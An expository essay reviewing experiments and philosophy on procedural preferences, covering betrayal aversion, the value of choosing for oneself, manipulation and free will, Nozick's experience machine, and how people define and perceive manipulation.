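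Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked each player for his minimum acceptable probability, the lowest chance of getting the $15 at which he would take the risk. For the urn games, they had sealed the real chance in an envelope beforehand. In the trust game, it was the share of strangers who had chosen to be trustworthy. If the real chance was at least as high as a player's minimum, he took the risk, and otherwise he got the safe $10. A player who overstated his minimum could miss a gamble he wanted, and one who understated it could end up in a gamble he didn't want, so players had a reason to answer truthfully.

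Someone who cared only about his average winnings would need a chance of 2 in 7, or about 0.29, because he risks $2 to gain $5. Players facing the urn alone asked for 0.37 on average. The average was 0.32 with a passive stranger, which was not significantly different, and 0.54 when the stranger decided.

Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008), in *Betrayal Aversion*, give a formula that turns this gap into a cost. Let the $15 be worth 1 to the player, and the $8 be worth 0 if it comes from the urn. His minimum of 0.32 for the urn is then also the value he puts on the safe $10. If betrayal makes the $8 worth −b instead of 0, he will be indifferent in the trust game when

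0.54 × 1 − 0.46 × b = 0.32

so b is about 0.48. That is nearly half the distance between the bad payoff and the good one. If we treat value as roughly proportional to money, being betrayed was as bad for the average player as losing another $3.35.

That calculation attributes the whole gap to betrayal, but Bohnet and Zeckhauser list other possible causes. Players may dislike giving up control or having to judge whether a stranger is honest. They may not want to put the stranger in an awkward position, or to owe their winnings to her kindness. Bohnet and Zeckhauser favour betrayal because employers in other experiments paid to punish workers who had taken a good wage and then shirked, which a dislike of losing control would not explain. But those employers were reacting to a betrayal that had already happened, and they may not have worried about it when they set the wage.

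Bohnet and colleagues repeated the experiment in five more countries, bringing the total to 833 participants. Across all six countries, people asked for a chance about 15 percentage points higher from a person than from the urn. The gap was largest in Oman, at 25 points, and smallest in China and Brazil, at 9 and 8 points, where it could easily have been due to chance. The United States gap of 22 points came from the original experiment. Men and women hardly differed.

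### Whether the gap is really about betrayal

A player's minimum acceptable probability measures betrayal aversion only if it does not depend on what he expects the real chance to be. Bohnet and colleagues argued that it shouldn't, because a rational player would consider each possible chance separately and report the lowest one he would accept.

In *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020) reply that most people don't reason this way. A player names his minimum before he learns the real chance, so he is likely to think about all the ways he could end up with $15, $10 or $8. His attitude to unknown odds, or ambiguity, then affects the number he names. Li and colleagues give an example in which this alone produces a gap like the one Bohnet and Zeckhauser found, even though the players don't mind betrayal at all.

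*Testing the Elicitation of the Minimum Acceptable Probability* reports some direct evidence that expectations matter: the same people name lower minimums when their prospects are worse. Bohnet and colleagues themselves mentioned that players might expect a mean experimenter to put a low number in the envelope. If players expected that, they would have asked for less from the urn than from other students, and the gap would have looked just like betrayal aversion.

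Li and colleagues then ran an experiment that did not use minimum acceptable probabilities. They offered people bets worth €15 on the letter marked on a card, on which snack a partner would pick, or on how a partner would divide the money in a trust game. For each bet, they found the known chance of winning €15 that the person liked equally well. People were averse to the unknown odds of the cards but not to those of a partner's choice, whether it concerned snacks or trust. However, they had more trouble telling likely from unlikely outcomes when the choice was about trust.

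This is good evidence that we can't assume a general dislike of unknown odds works the same way with people as with cards. I would be more cautious about concluding from it that nobody minds betrayal.

The bets covered everything the partner might do, including keeping most of the money. In some of them a person won €15 because her partner had been selfish, and betting on that is not much like trusting him.

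Telling people the odds removes the ambiguity. Fetchenhauer and Dunning, in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, let people keep $5 or hand it over for a chance of getting $10 back. They told participants that the chance of meeting a trustworthy person was either 46% or 80%, and also offered them a lottery. At 80%, people were about equally willing to trust and to gamble. At 46%, they preferred to trust the person, which is the opposite of betrayal aversion. But the lottery had no second player, so some may have chosen to trust because they liked the idea of somebody else getting the money.

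*Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* reports two more studies, with 841 participants, which matched how likely people thought they were to win in each game. Participants again risked more on a person than on a lottery. The proposed explanation is that people feel uneasy about signalling distrust, and so trust a stranger even when they doubt her. Turning down a lottery does not signal distrust of anyone, so if this explanation is right, the results count against betrayal aversion but not against the idea that people care about how an outcome is reached.

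Other experiments support betrayal aversion. In *What you don't know won't hurt you*, Aimone and Houser changed how players' uncertainty about the other person was resolved, and found that the prospect of betrayal substantially reduced trust. Polipciuc (2022) reports in *Group identity and betrayal* that Butler and Miller found the effect disappeared or reversed when players knew that the other person didn't know how her choice would affect them. That fits the results from the moonlighting game, since someone who doesn't know the consequences can't intend them.

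Polipciuc also ran two very similar experiments on students, seven months apart, using a design that kept each player's beliefs about the odds the same in both games. She found betrayal aversion in the first experiment but not in the second. In her review of the field, most studies that equalise the odds and tell participants about them find no significant role for betrayal aversion. She reports that Engelmann, Friedrichsen and colleagues removed possible motives for trusting one at a time in *Decomposing Trust*, and found that betrayal aversion mattered by itself only when people were far more confident in others than people usually are.

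The evidence for betrayal aversion is therefore much weaker than the evidence that people punish a chosen harm more than an accidental one. Building a fixed extra aversion to human risk into a model of what people want would be a mistake, since that aversion seems to vanish or reverse with small changes in the game. The original participants may still have had a real preference, but the number they gave probably also reflects confusion about unknown odds, and no one has a good way to tell how much.

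### Deciding for oneself

People often have an instrumental reason to want to choose their own payoff, because they know their tastes better than anyone else does. Bartling, Fehr and Herz designed an experiment to separate this benefit from the value of the right to decide itself, and most of their participants valued that right beyond what it earned them.

*Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2020) describes several other experiments with similar results. Leotti and Delgado offered people a white box that led straight to a payoff and a black box that led to a further choice between two boxes. The payoffs were equally good on both paths, but 64% preferred the black box. Szrek and Baron found that people would pay more for the same insurance policies if they could choose among them than if somebody assigned them one. In a hypothetical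 question from Tyler, 62% of retirees preferred an investment plan with average returns and a chance to discuss their needs with an adviser over a plan with above-average returns and no discussion.

DeCaro and colleagues tested whether choosing still matters when the result is bad. In their experiment, 79 undergraduates played a trainee salesperson. A simulated manager let them decide how to approach the customer on some sales and gave them an order on others. Students who disobeyed an order had to repeat the trial until they followed it. The computer picked the payoffs at random and made them identical in both cases, so the students' decisions had no effect on what they earned. After each sale, the students rated their satisfaction with the result from 1 to 9.

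For gains, the average rating was 7.14 when students had chosen and 6.59 when they had followed orders. For losses, the averages were 2.43 and 2.26, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a second experiment, 108 students drew cards from four decks and rated each result from 1 to 11. Choosing raised satisfaction with gains from 8.14 to 8.86 and with losses from 2.32 to 2.55, and this time the small effect on losses was statistically significant. Together, the two experiments suggest that choosing slightly raised satisfaction with losses, although according to the abstract it made no difference.

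The losses in the card game were also mild. DeCaro and colleagues told students that most people averaged $5, and the study counted anything from $1 to $4 as a loss, so nobody had to hand over money.

DeCaro and colleagues think that losses draw people's attention to the money and away from how they got it. Another possibility, at least in the sales task, is that students took credit for their gains. A student who had picked the approach herself could believe that she had made the sale, when the computer had determined the result. She might be less likely to hold herself responsible for a lost sale. Some of the extra satisfaction would then rest on a false belief about her influence, as some of the fairness ratings may have in the workload experiment.

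The managers differed in more than whether they allowed a choice. One said things like "You're free to handle this however you like", and the other said "Always do as I say", so students may have been reacting to rudeness. Some of the students in the sales task also worked with a computer that picked the approach at random while they watched. With one exception, they were not significantly more or less satisfied under the computer than under either manager. If the lack of choice was what bothered them, they should have disliked the computer about as much as the bossy manager. Only 64 students saw the computer, so the result does not settle the matter, but DeCaro and colleagues agree that a person who deliberately overrides you is probably worse than a machine that leaves you out of the decision.

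After the card game, DeCaro and colleagues measured how much pay students would give up to be allowed to choose. The students imagined playing again and picked between job offers from the two managers. The manager who allowed choice always paid less. When he paid $1 less, 64% took his offer. At $2 less, 36% did, and at $8 less, 7% did. Students were also somewhat more willing to give up pay for choice when both offers were above the usual $5 than when both were below it.

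Frey and colleagues proposed measuring procedural preferences by the pay people would forgo, and this is a small example. For the typical student, working for the permissive manager was worth between $1 and $2 on a scale that ran from $1 to $9. The offers were imaginary, though, and the amount reflects every difference between the managers, including their manners. The value of choosing also varies with the kind of decision. DeCaro and colleagues cite a study in which most people would not give up their right to vote at any price, although a single vote almost never changes an election.

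People would sometimes pay to avoid choosing. Their reason may be instrumental, as when they leave a decision to someone more skilled, such as a doctor. But Beattie and co-authors asked people to imagine that two of their children were ill, with only enough bone marrow to save one.

Most participants (82%) wanted fate to settle which child lived, for instance because only one was a biological match, rather than decide themselves. One child would die either way, so they wanted to avoid having chosen which.

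## The same desire or experience, produced by a manipulator or by ordinary causes

In the money games, another person could change what a player received but not what she wanted. Other kinds of interference can change what a person wants. Suppose a neuroscientist secretly gives a woman a passion for chess. She could have developed exactly the same passion by being raised by a father who loved the game. She would play the same games and enjoy them as much either way, so it is hard to say what, if anything, the neuroscientist has taken from her.

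Philosophers know this puzzle mainly from the debate about free will, where the implanted desire is usually a desire to kill. Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including what people do. Compatibilists think people could still act freely and deserve blame if determinism were true, and incompatibilists disagree. Both sides imagine manipulators who rebuild a person's mind through brain surgery or years of indoctrination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "global" manipulation, to distinguish it from everyday tactics such as guilt trips, and notes that few people have explored how the two are connected.

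### Four ways to make a murderer

In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), the incompatibilist Derk Pereboom describes Professor Plum, who kills Ms White for selfish reasons. By the usual compatibilist standards, nothing is wrong with Plum's mind. No irresistible urge drives him, and he approves of the desire he acts on. He would have chosen differently in some situations where his reasons were different, and he usually follows moral reasons when he has less to gain by ignoring them. Pereboom gives four versions of how Plum came to reason this way:

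- Neuroscientists manipulate his brain directly to make him reason selfishly.
- Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to grow up selfish.
- His family and community drilled selfishness into him when he was too young to resist.
- He had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world.

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not to blame in the first case. He finds no difference between one case and the next that could make Plum responsible, so he concludes that Plum is not to blame in the last case either. He argues that causes outside Plum's control determine what Plum does in all four cases. If he is right, the neuroscientist left the chess player with no less control over her desires than an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world would have.

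Some critics reply that the first Plum differs from ordinary people. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that a manipulator's activity changes the kind of process that leads to the killing, so that it is not an exercise of Plum's own intentional agency. Other critics accept that the Plums are alike but say all four are to blame.

### The history of a desire

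The second reply follows from Harry Frankfurt's theory. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) explains that, on this theory, free will depends only on how a person's mind is organised when she acts. Roughly, she is free if she wants to be moved by the desire that moves her. Frankfurt agreed that a manipulator who kept adjusting someone's mind would make that person unfree. But if the manipulator installed a stable character and then left it alone, Frankfurt saw no reason to deny that the person could act freely and be responsible. On this view, the chess player has lost nothing as long as she is glad to love chess.

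But the neuroscientist could have implanted the gladness too. Some philosophers therefore think that whether a desire is a person's own depends on how she came to have it. John Christman's test is whether she resisted the process that produced the desire, or would have resisted if she had paid attention to it while able to reflect clearly. The chess player would probably have resisted the neuroscientist but not her father. That matches what most people would say about her, but it doesn't explain why she would resist only one of them. If she would object simply because a stranger was tampering with her brain, the test relies on the reaction we wanted to explain.

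Alfred Mele also thinks history matters. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) begins with his example of Chuck and Sally. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger, he enjoyed torturing animals but had misgivings, which he freely set out to get rid of. Sally was a kind woman until brainwashers gave her values like Chuck's overnight. She now kills someone and approves of it as fully as he would. Frankfurt has to judge them alike. Mele blames Chuck but not Sally, because Chuck shaped his own values while the brainwashers bypassed Sally's ability to shape hers.

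Sally lost her old values when she was brainwashed, but she would also have lost them if a bolt of lightning had altered her brain in the same way. De Marco and Cyr compare two families of theories, which both treat how her values changed as important but seem to disagree about the lightning. On bypassing views, Sally has an excuse because the change went around her own powers of reflection, as a change caused by lightning would. On manipulator-focused views, being subject to another agent's will matters in itself, so the brainwashers harmed her freedom in a way that lightning would not.

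### Blame for a planned crime

Experiments can test which of these things ordinary people respond to, although participants are usually asked about blame, not about whether the person has lost anything. In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw told 78 people about industrial workers in a small Eastern European country in the 1950s. The workers are short of food, hear on the government news channel that a village has plenty, and raid it, killing innocent people. In one version, the government had destroyed farm machinery and food stores because it wanted the workers to attack, and in the other it had destroyed them by accident during an economic programme. Nothing in the story suggests that the workers know what the government intends, so their situation looks the same to them in both versions.

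People blamed the workers less when the government had planned the attack (average rating 4.35) than when the shortage was an accident (5.32; d = 0.62). In a second experiment, with 334 people, the government always planned an attack on one particular village, and the workers raided either that village or another one. People blamed the workers slightly less for raiding the intended village (3.89) than for raiding the other one (4.27; d = 0.22), but blamed the government about equally in both cases.

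Phillips and Shaw think that people see a government with a plan as the cause of what the workers did. In a third experiment, people agreed more strongly that the government had made or caused the workers to attack when it had intended the attack (5.02 against 3.98). Another possible explanation is that people have a limited amount of blame to assign, so blaming a wicked government more leaves less for the workers. Across four different stories, Phillips and Shaw found that ratings of how far the third party had made someone act accounted statistically for part of the drop in blame, while ratings of how wrongly the third party had behaved did not.

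People also rated the workers' situation as an equally strong cause in both versions, so they probably did not imagine a worse famine when the government had planned it. But they may have imagined more interference, since the news about the village's food came from the government's channel, and a reader who knows about the plan could easily take the broadcast as bait. Imagined interference can't be the whole explanation, because the other stories produced a similar effect.

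*Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports seven experiments, each with 480 people, designed to find out which part of manipulation matters. In one story, a tourist at the top of a Manhattan skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's cup of coffee. The drug makes him desperately want to kill someone, and he jumps up, knocks over the table and kills a man, as the tourist intended. In the comparison story, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman kills the man because he would rather kill someone than be scalded. On a scale from 1 to 7 that combined moral responsibility, free will, blame and causation, the businessman and his counterparts in the other stories averaged 3.52 when a person had manipulated them and 5.74 when the cause was an animal or object.

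The other experiments added the features of manipulation one at a time. These are the average responsibility ratings for the second person in the chain, such as the businessman:

| Feature added to the first cause | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Being human | 2.77 | 2.75 |
| Acting on purpose | 3.96 | 3.63 |
| Foreseeing what the second person will do | 3.92 | 4.20 |
| Intending what the second person does | 5.83 | 5.47 |
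| Intending the death as well | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| Using mind control or similar means | 5.42 | 3.63 |

The second person also acted more deliberately in the later experiments, so the figures are comparable only within a row. The first three features made no statistically significant difference. Each of the two intentions lowered the second person's responsibility by about half a point or less, and mind control lowered it by 1.8 points.

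The smaller effects also worked in reverse. When the businessman intended the death, people held the tourist less responsible, though nothing the businessman did could have caused the tourist to drop anything. Only mind control changed judgments of the manipulated person much more than judgments of the manipulator. So some of what Phillips and Shaw found may come from two people wanting the same result rather than from one seeming to control the other.

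Murray and Lombrozo explain their results by what would have happened if things had gone differently. If a wall stands between Romeo and Juliet, Romeo will find a way around it, but iron filings blocked from a magnet will stay where they are. Similarly, someone who wants Cedric dead would probably have tried something else if the first plan had failed, so Cedric's death depends less on the businessman. If people reason this way, they are making a claim about how else events could have gone, and that claim can be right or wrong.

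However, the stories do not keep the desire the same. The businessman with the pigeon was already the kind of man who would kill to avoid hot coffee, but the drugged businessman may have been gentle before he was drugged. People may therefore have been judging two different characters, and a fairer comparison would have the pigeon drop the drug. An experiment by Adam Feltz, which Murray and Lombrozo describe, comes closer to this. People excused a man significantly less when the manipulation came from a brain tumour than when it came from another person. That supports the manipulator-focused view, since a tumour also bypasses a person's reasoning.

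### Whether the desire is still his own

In *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, Sripada (2011) argued instead that the manipulator matters mainly because of the damage he seems to do. He told 240 people about Bill, who thinks carefully, kills Mrs White and fully approves of having done it. Dr Z, an expert in indoctrination, had planned to raise Bill from infancy to want her dead. In one version, Dr Z carried out the plan. In the other, a different family adopted Bill at the last minute, and Bill came to hate Mrs White by chance. Only 36% agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will when Dr Z had raised him, compared with 91% when the hatred arose by chance.

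This is close to the original puzzle, because Bill ends up with the same desire either way. But many people thought the manipulation left him with a different mind. They suspected that Dr Z had fed Bill false information, or that deep down the real Bill did not want to kill anyone. Statistically, these two suspicions accounted for 82% of the effect of manipulation, and the rest could have been due to chance. Sripada then gave another 120 people the manipulated version with an extra paragraph saying that Bill had learned right from wrong, knew the truth about Mrs White and had core values that permitted killing her. This time, 66% said he acted of his own free will.

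If Sripada is right, much of the objection to Dr Z is instrumental in the sense used earlier. People take the manipulation as a sign of hidden damage, much as they might take processing as a sign of residues in the water, and many drop the objection when they learn that the damage isn't there. Some of the objection seems to remain, though, since 66% is still well short of 91%.

Björnsson's *Outsourcing the deep self* objected to the wording of Sripada's questions. One statement said that the real Bill did not truly want to kill Mrs White and did it only because Dr Z wanted him to. Someone could agree with that just because Dr Z was the cause, without thinking that Bill's mind was damaged or divided. Björnsson removed Dr Z from these statements, replaced a question about control with one about punishment, and analysed the answers of 301 people. This time, suspicions that Bill's mind was damaged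 left 43% of the effect unexplained. The answers also fitted better with the reverse order, in which people first decide that Bill is less free and then conclude that the killing was not what he really wanted.

Cova, in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, replies that questions about who someone is "deep down" are vague, and that imprecise answers would leave part of the effect unexplained even if Sripada were completely right. Both sides rely on correlations between answers that the same people gave at about the same time, which are weak evidence of which judgement came first. Björnsson found that average agreement that the killing did not reflect the real Bill rose from 1.9 to 3.3, on a scale from 1 to 7, when Dr Z had raised him. People thought the implanted desire was less Bill's own, but on average they still leaned towards thinking it was his.

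Cova also tested whether the manipulator's goal matters. In a study with 391 usable responses, Dr Z planned for Bill either to kill Mrs White or to save her. On a scale from −3 to 3, manipulation lowered ratings of Bill's responsibility from 2.61 to 1.29 for the killing, but only from 1.44 to 1.31 for the rescue. Cova had predicted this, because people tend to believe that everyone is good deep down, so a good act seems to come from the real Bill even if someone else planned it. But ratings of Bill's free will fell by well over a point in both cases. People seem to have thought that the manipulated rescuer was less free, yet given him almost as much credit as one who wasn't manipulated.

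If a manipulator acts before a person exists, there is no earlier character to damage. Mele's zygote argument uses such a case, and Cova adapted it for another experiment. A goddess called Diane, who can see the future, creates an embryo knowing that it will grow into Bill, who will kill his aunt for her money on his thirtieth birthday. She never interferes again. In another version, Bill gives his inheritance to found a homeless shelter. Across the two versions, 88% of people held him responsible.

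Even so, people rated his responsibility for the murder at 1.90 on average, compared with 2.73 when Diane had not created him. They also rated it lower, at 2.23, when she created him but was only 95% sure of what he would do. So people reacted to Diane's role even when she had not made the murder certain, which is a problem for anyone who uses such cases to argue against determinism. Her involvement made no significant difference to how responsible people held him for the shelter.

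Since Diane never overwrote anything, this looks like a reaction to the designer herself. But people also agreed less firmly that Bill's own decisions and wishes had played a part in the murder. The story described him as an ordinary, rational man who killed his aunt after long deliberation. Some readers apparently did not believe that description, or thought a mind somebody had designed could not really make decisions.

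### Nozick's experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick raised a similar question about experiences. He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would think and feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick thought we would have good reasons to refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things and not only feel as if we are doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

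When Dan Weijers put the choice to students for *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), 84% refused. But some of them gave reasons that the story was meant to rule out, such as the risk that the machine would break down.

People might also refuse because they are attached to the life they have. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice. A stranger comes to your door and tells you that, by mistake, you have spent your whole life in an experience machine. You can stay or go back to reality. When the stranger said nothing about their real life, 46% of students chose to stay. When he said they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay. When he said they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, half did.

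If people cared only about living in reality, they would all have left, even for prison. De Brigard suggests that many people choose whatever they are used to, which psychologists call status quo bias. We can roughly estimate how many by comparing Weijers's result with De Brigard's version that gave no details of real life. Suppose the two groups of students were alike, so that 84% would refuse to enter the machine and 54% would leave it. Then between 38% and 54% would choose reality both times, and between 30% and 46% would keep whichever life they already had. The true figures could be quite different, because De Brigard's groups were small and the two stories were not exact opposites.

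Keeping the life you have is not necessarily a bias, either. A woman who learns that her world is a simulation could stay because she still loves the people in it, or because she knows almost nothing about the life outside. To reduce the influence of people's own attachments, Weijers asked about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Opinion was split roughly evenly. But asking about a stranger may lead people to give more weight to his comfort than to his wish to know the truth, since they can't tell how much he cares about the truth.

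Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), in *Nozick's Experience Machine*, looked at how much of the refusal was due to the machine itself. Only 29% of their participants would plug into it, but 53% would take a pill that gave them similarly pleasant experiences. A pill is more familiar than a tank and electrodes, so distrust of the machine could explain some of the difference. But someone who takes a pill can still go to work and see her real friends, so part of the difference may come from keeping contact with the world. A large majority would take a pill that instead improved how well they functioned, which counts against the idea that people mainly object to an artificial source. They seem much happier with artificial help if they still do things themselves.

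Attachment to the status quo probably explains a large minority of the refusals, and distrust of the machine explains some too. People tend to distrust what they are not used to, so the two explanations overlap and their shares can't simply be added. That still leaves a substantial group, perhaps half of those asked, who seem to want their experiences to come from the real world.

Whether they have a procedural preference depends on what counts as the outcome. If the outcome is only how life feels, they do, because they prefer one way of getting the same feelings over another. But a woman in the tank has no friends and has written no novel, and most people would call that a different outcome from really having done so. Their objection to the machine may therefore have nothing to do with interference. A fever that gave her the same lifelong dream by accident would leave her just as friendless,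 and none of these surveys tested whether people would mind the fever less than the machine.

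## What people report when asked how they have been manipulated

People are far more likely to meet someone who nags, flatters or sulks to get their way than a neuroscientist who implants desires. Researchers have asked people to describe manipulation in their own lives and to say how free they felt at the time. The answers depend on what people count as manipulation, and philosophers disagree about how to define it.

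### What counts as manipulation

One common answer is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest example if it worked as well as people imagine. A viewer would buy a Coke because of a message she never noticed. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that everyday tactics rarely bypass reasoning so completely. A woman whose friend makes her feel guilty about missing his birthday still thinks about whether to go, and the guilt is one of the things she thinks about. If philosophers widened the definition to cover every influence that works by something other than reasons, it would include dressing up for a job interview, which gives the employer little evidence of what the applicant is normally like.

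In an influential version of this idea, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This fits a surgeon who influences patients by how she describes an operation's risks. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive than when they hear that 10% die, and few of them would guess that the wording had influenced them. The definition doesn't fit a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone, because they know exactly what he is doing.

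Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, raises another objection to the view that manipulation has to be hidden. Suppose a car salesman tells a buyer to imagine what his colleagues will think when they see him in the car, and the buyer sees through it. On that view the salesman has not manipulated anyone, and Klenk thinks it wrong that this should depend on how alert the buyer was. But manipulating someone may require success, as deceiving someone does. A person who tells a lie that nobody believes has still lied, but has not deceived anyone.

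Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them, for instance by making that person angry when nothing justifies anger. Shakespeare's Iago does this to Othello by filling him with groundless suspicion. But teenagers who press a friend to smoke may not be tricking him, since they really will think less of him if he refuses.

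The smoking case is easy to explain if manipulation is pressure that stops short of force. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who agrees to take a drug because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. He isn't convinced he should take it, and he could refuse, but refusing would be awkward. Pressure can't be the only form of manipulation, because a person can manipulate someone by misleading him without pressuring him. Most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

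Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers most cases, but it doesn't explain why we use one word for both. Noggle suggested in 2025 that both work by getting someone to make a mistake. The victim of a trick ends up with a faulty belief or feeling, while the victim of pressure gives in against her better judgement. His claim about pressure is doubtful, since someone who gives in to a sulking friend may have sensibly decided that the evening isn't worth an argument. Shlomo Cohen argued the same year that no strict definition will work, and that an influence is more manipulative the more closely it resembles the clearest examples.

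Klenk looks instead at what the manipulator cares about. On his account, you manipulate someone if you try to get her to do, think or feel something by a method you chose without caring whether it shows her any reasons for doing so. His example is Zaire, who works in online marketing and is about to turn 30. She sees more and more advertisements for baby products and knows why, but still begins to doubt her plan not to have children. The advertisers don't hide anything from her or threaten her. They want a sale, and would presumably have shown her the same advertisements whether or not these gave her a reason to have a child.

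By this standard, much ordinary selling is manipulation. Klenk accepts that, because he uses the word neutrally and leaves open whether a given case is wrong. But his definition then does not separate the influence people complain about from other influence. The definition also fits one of his own examples poorly. In it, a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she feels guilty and cancels the trip. Klenk counts this as manipulation, but the father thinks she ought to feel guilty, so he may well be trying to show her what he considers a good reason.

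In *Defining Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025) tries out eight definitions and suggests that the last may be the best available for law and policy. It defines manipulation as influence that is intended to affect thought or action, does not involve lies or deception, and fails to respect the victim's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". He began with versions limited to trickery but broadened them to include guilt. For example, his grandmother once urged his mother to visit by saying that she and his grandfather would probably die soon. His grandmother wasn't trying to deceive anyone, but his mother felt manipulated.

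Sunstein admits that this definition is a little too broad, because someone who talks down to you also fails to respect your capacity to choose but isn't necessarily manipulating you. The definition also misses some cases. A seducer can manipulate someone into falling in love, even though nobody expects people to fall in love by deliberating.

None of these definitions, except perhaps Noggle's, requires the victim to end up worse off. Sunstein criticises another philosopher, Anne Barnhill, for including self-interest in her definition, because a salesman can manipulate you into buying a car you end up enjoying. Someone who likes the car but still resents the salesman is objecting to how he got them to buy it. Sunstein thinks such people typically ask, "Why wasn't I allowed to decide for myself?"

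### The examples people give

For *Overstepping the boundaries of free choice*, Osman asked 399 people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States to describe a typical situation in which someone had used psychological research on the unconscious to manipulate behaviour. About 45% gave an example from marketing, and 18% gave one from research itself, such as a psychology or medical study. Of the 106 people who mentioned advertising, 45% referred to subliminal messages or something similar. According to Queen Mary University of London's *People think marketing and political campaigns use psychology to influence their behaviours*, common examples also included jingles and supermarkets that place goods at eye level.

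Many people therefore thought of subliminal advertising, which philosophers also use to illustrate bypassing reason. But the question steered them towards it. Osman had told them that the unconscious guides what we do without our knowing how, so they had little reason to mention manipulation by a sulking friend. Subliminal advertising is also an odd thing to worry about most, because psychologists have not settled whether it works, and it is probably much less powerful than its reputation suggests.

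A larger study, *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs*, published in 2025, asked 961 people of 46 nationalities, living in 27 countries, to describe a personal experience in which they suspected unconscious manipulation. They then rated, among other things, how aware of it they had been, how well it had worked, how freely they had chosen and how much it concerned them. Marketing again made up 45% of the examples. Research and the media accounted for 11% each, politics for 3%, and therapy, typically hypnosis, for 2%.

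Respondents believed they had kept some freedom of choice, whatever the example. Neither the kind of example nor the person's place of residence, age, gender, education, religiosity or politics reliably predicted the ratings of free choice and awareness. The evidence does not fully support the researchers' conclusion that people almost everywhere think about unconscious manipulation in much the same way. The study averaged only about 36 people per country of residence, so it could easily have missed real differences between countries. The researchers also asked everyone a question based on the assumption that manipulation works on the unconscious.

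### Manipulated but still free

Osman found that people who rated an influence as more unconscious did not rate the behaviour as less free, although she had expected them to see the two as opposed. She had another 198 people rate 16 of the examples from her first experiment on scales from 0 to 10, including how far the influence was unconscious and how far the behaviour was a free choice.

This result compares people with one another, using each person's average over all 16 examples, so it doesn't show that an individual thinks a strongly manipulative situation leaves her as free as a mild one. Ratings did differ by the kind of situation, with people rating freedom and conscious control above unconscious influence in political examples and below it in therapy.

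In The Conversation's *Free Will*, Osman pooled the ratings from eight such studies, with 1,230 participants. Of more than 14,000 ratings of free choice, 8.4% were "complete" and 3.7% were "none at all". For unconscious manipulation, the figures were 9% and 3.4%. The great majority of ratings fell in between, which suggests that most people don't see manipulation as all or nothing. People can report both free choice and manipulation without contradiction, because a jingle can make you slightly more likely to buy a brand of toothpaste and still leave most of the decision to you.

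People also answer differently when the question is about themselves. *Public perceptions of manipulations on behavior outside of awareness* (2024) reports three studies. In one, 222 people judged situations in general and suspected manipulation most often in research and therapy. In the other two, 377 and 283 people judged situations they had experienced themselves and suspected it most often in the media and marketing. The simplest explanation is that few people have had hypnotherapy but almost everyone sees advertisements. Different people gave the general and personal ratings, so part of the difference could also come from who answered.

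*Impact of personalizing experiences of manipulation outside of awareness on autonomy* (2024) describes four studies with just over 100 people each. Two emphasised that someone could have manipulated the respondents in the ways described, and two emphasised that someone actually had. Higher ratings of manipulation went with lower ratings of free will, and this link was stronger when the wording was more personal. In a pooled analysis of all the available results, the link was strongest for sleep research, hypnotherapy, and subliminal priming and advertising.

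In The Conversation, Osman suggests that people think they can be manipulated and still choose freely partly because they doubt that the methods would work on them. Studies of advertising test for this belief by asking people to rate its effect on themselves and on others separately. If Osman is right, people who are told that a method did work on them should find manipulation and freedom harder to reconcile, as they did in the 2024 experiments. She also suggests that people don't much mind being steered towards one cheap toothpaste over another, but would want to say that their vote was their own. If so, their ratings of how free a decision was may reflect how much they care about it.

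### What makes a campaign seem manipulative

Osman's questions were based on the assumption that manipulation works on the unconscious. Dekker (2024), in *Steps towards understanding perceived manipulation in environmental government communication*, tried to find out which features make people see an influence as manipulative. Klenk co-supervised the work, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology.

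Dekker showed 100 Dutch people an invented campaign that used social norms, meaning what other people do or approve of, to change people's energy use. The campaign came from either the government or an energy supplier, and it either gave reasons for its goal or did not. Participants judged how manipulative the campaign seemed and how far it bypassed rational thinking, hid its influence, used trickery and was indifferent to whether people had reasons to go along with it.

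People who thought the campaign bypassed rational thinking, or that its makers were indifferent, tended to find it more manipulative. Their judgements of trickery and covertness did not significantly predict how manipulative they found it. But when participants described manipulation in their own words, they often mentioned tricks and hidden influence.

What people say about manipulation need not conflict with their ratings of the campaign. When people explain what manipulation is, they probably think of more striking examples than a request to save energy. If hardly anybody thought the campaign was a trick, opinions about trickery would have varied too little to predict anything else. The result therefore applies to one fairly open campaign and does not show that trickery plays little part in the ordinary concept of manipulation.

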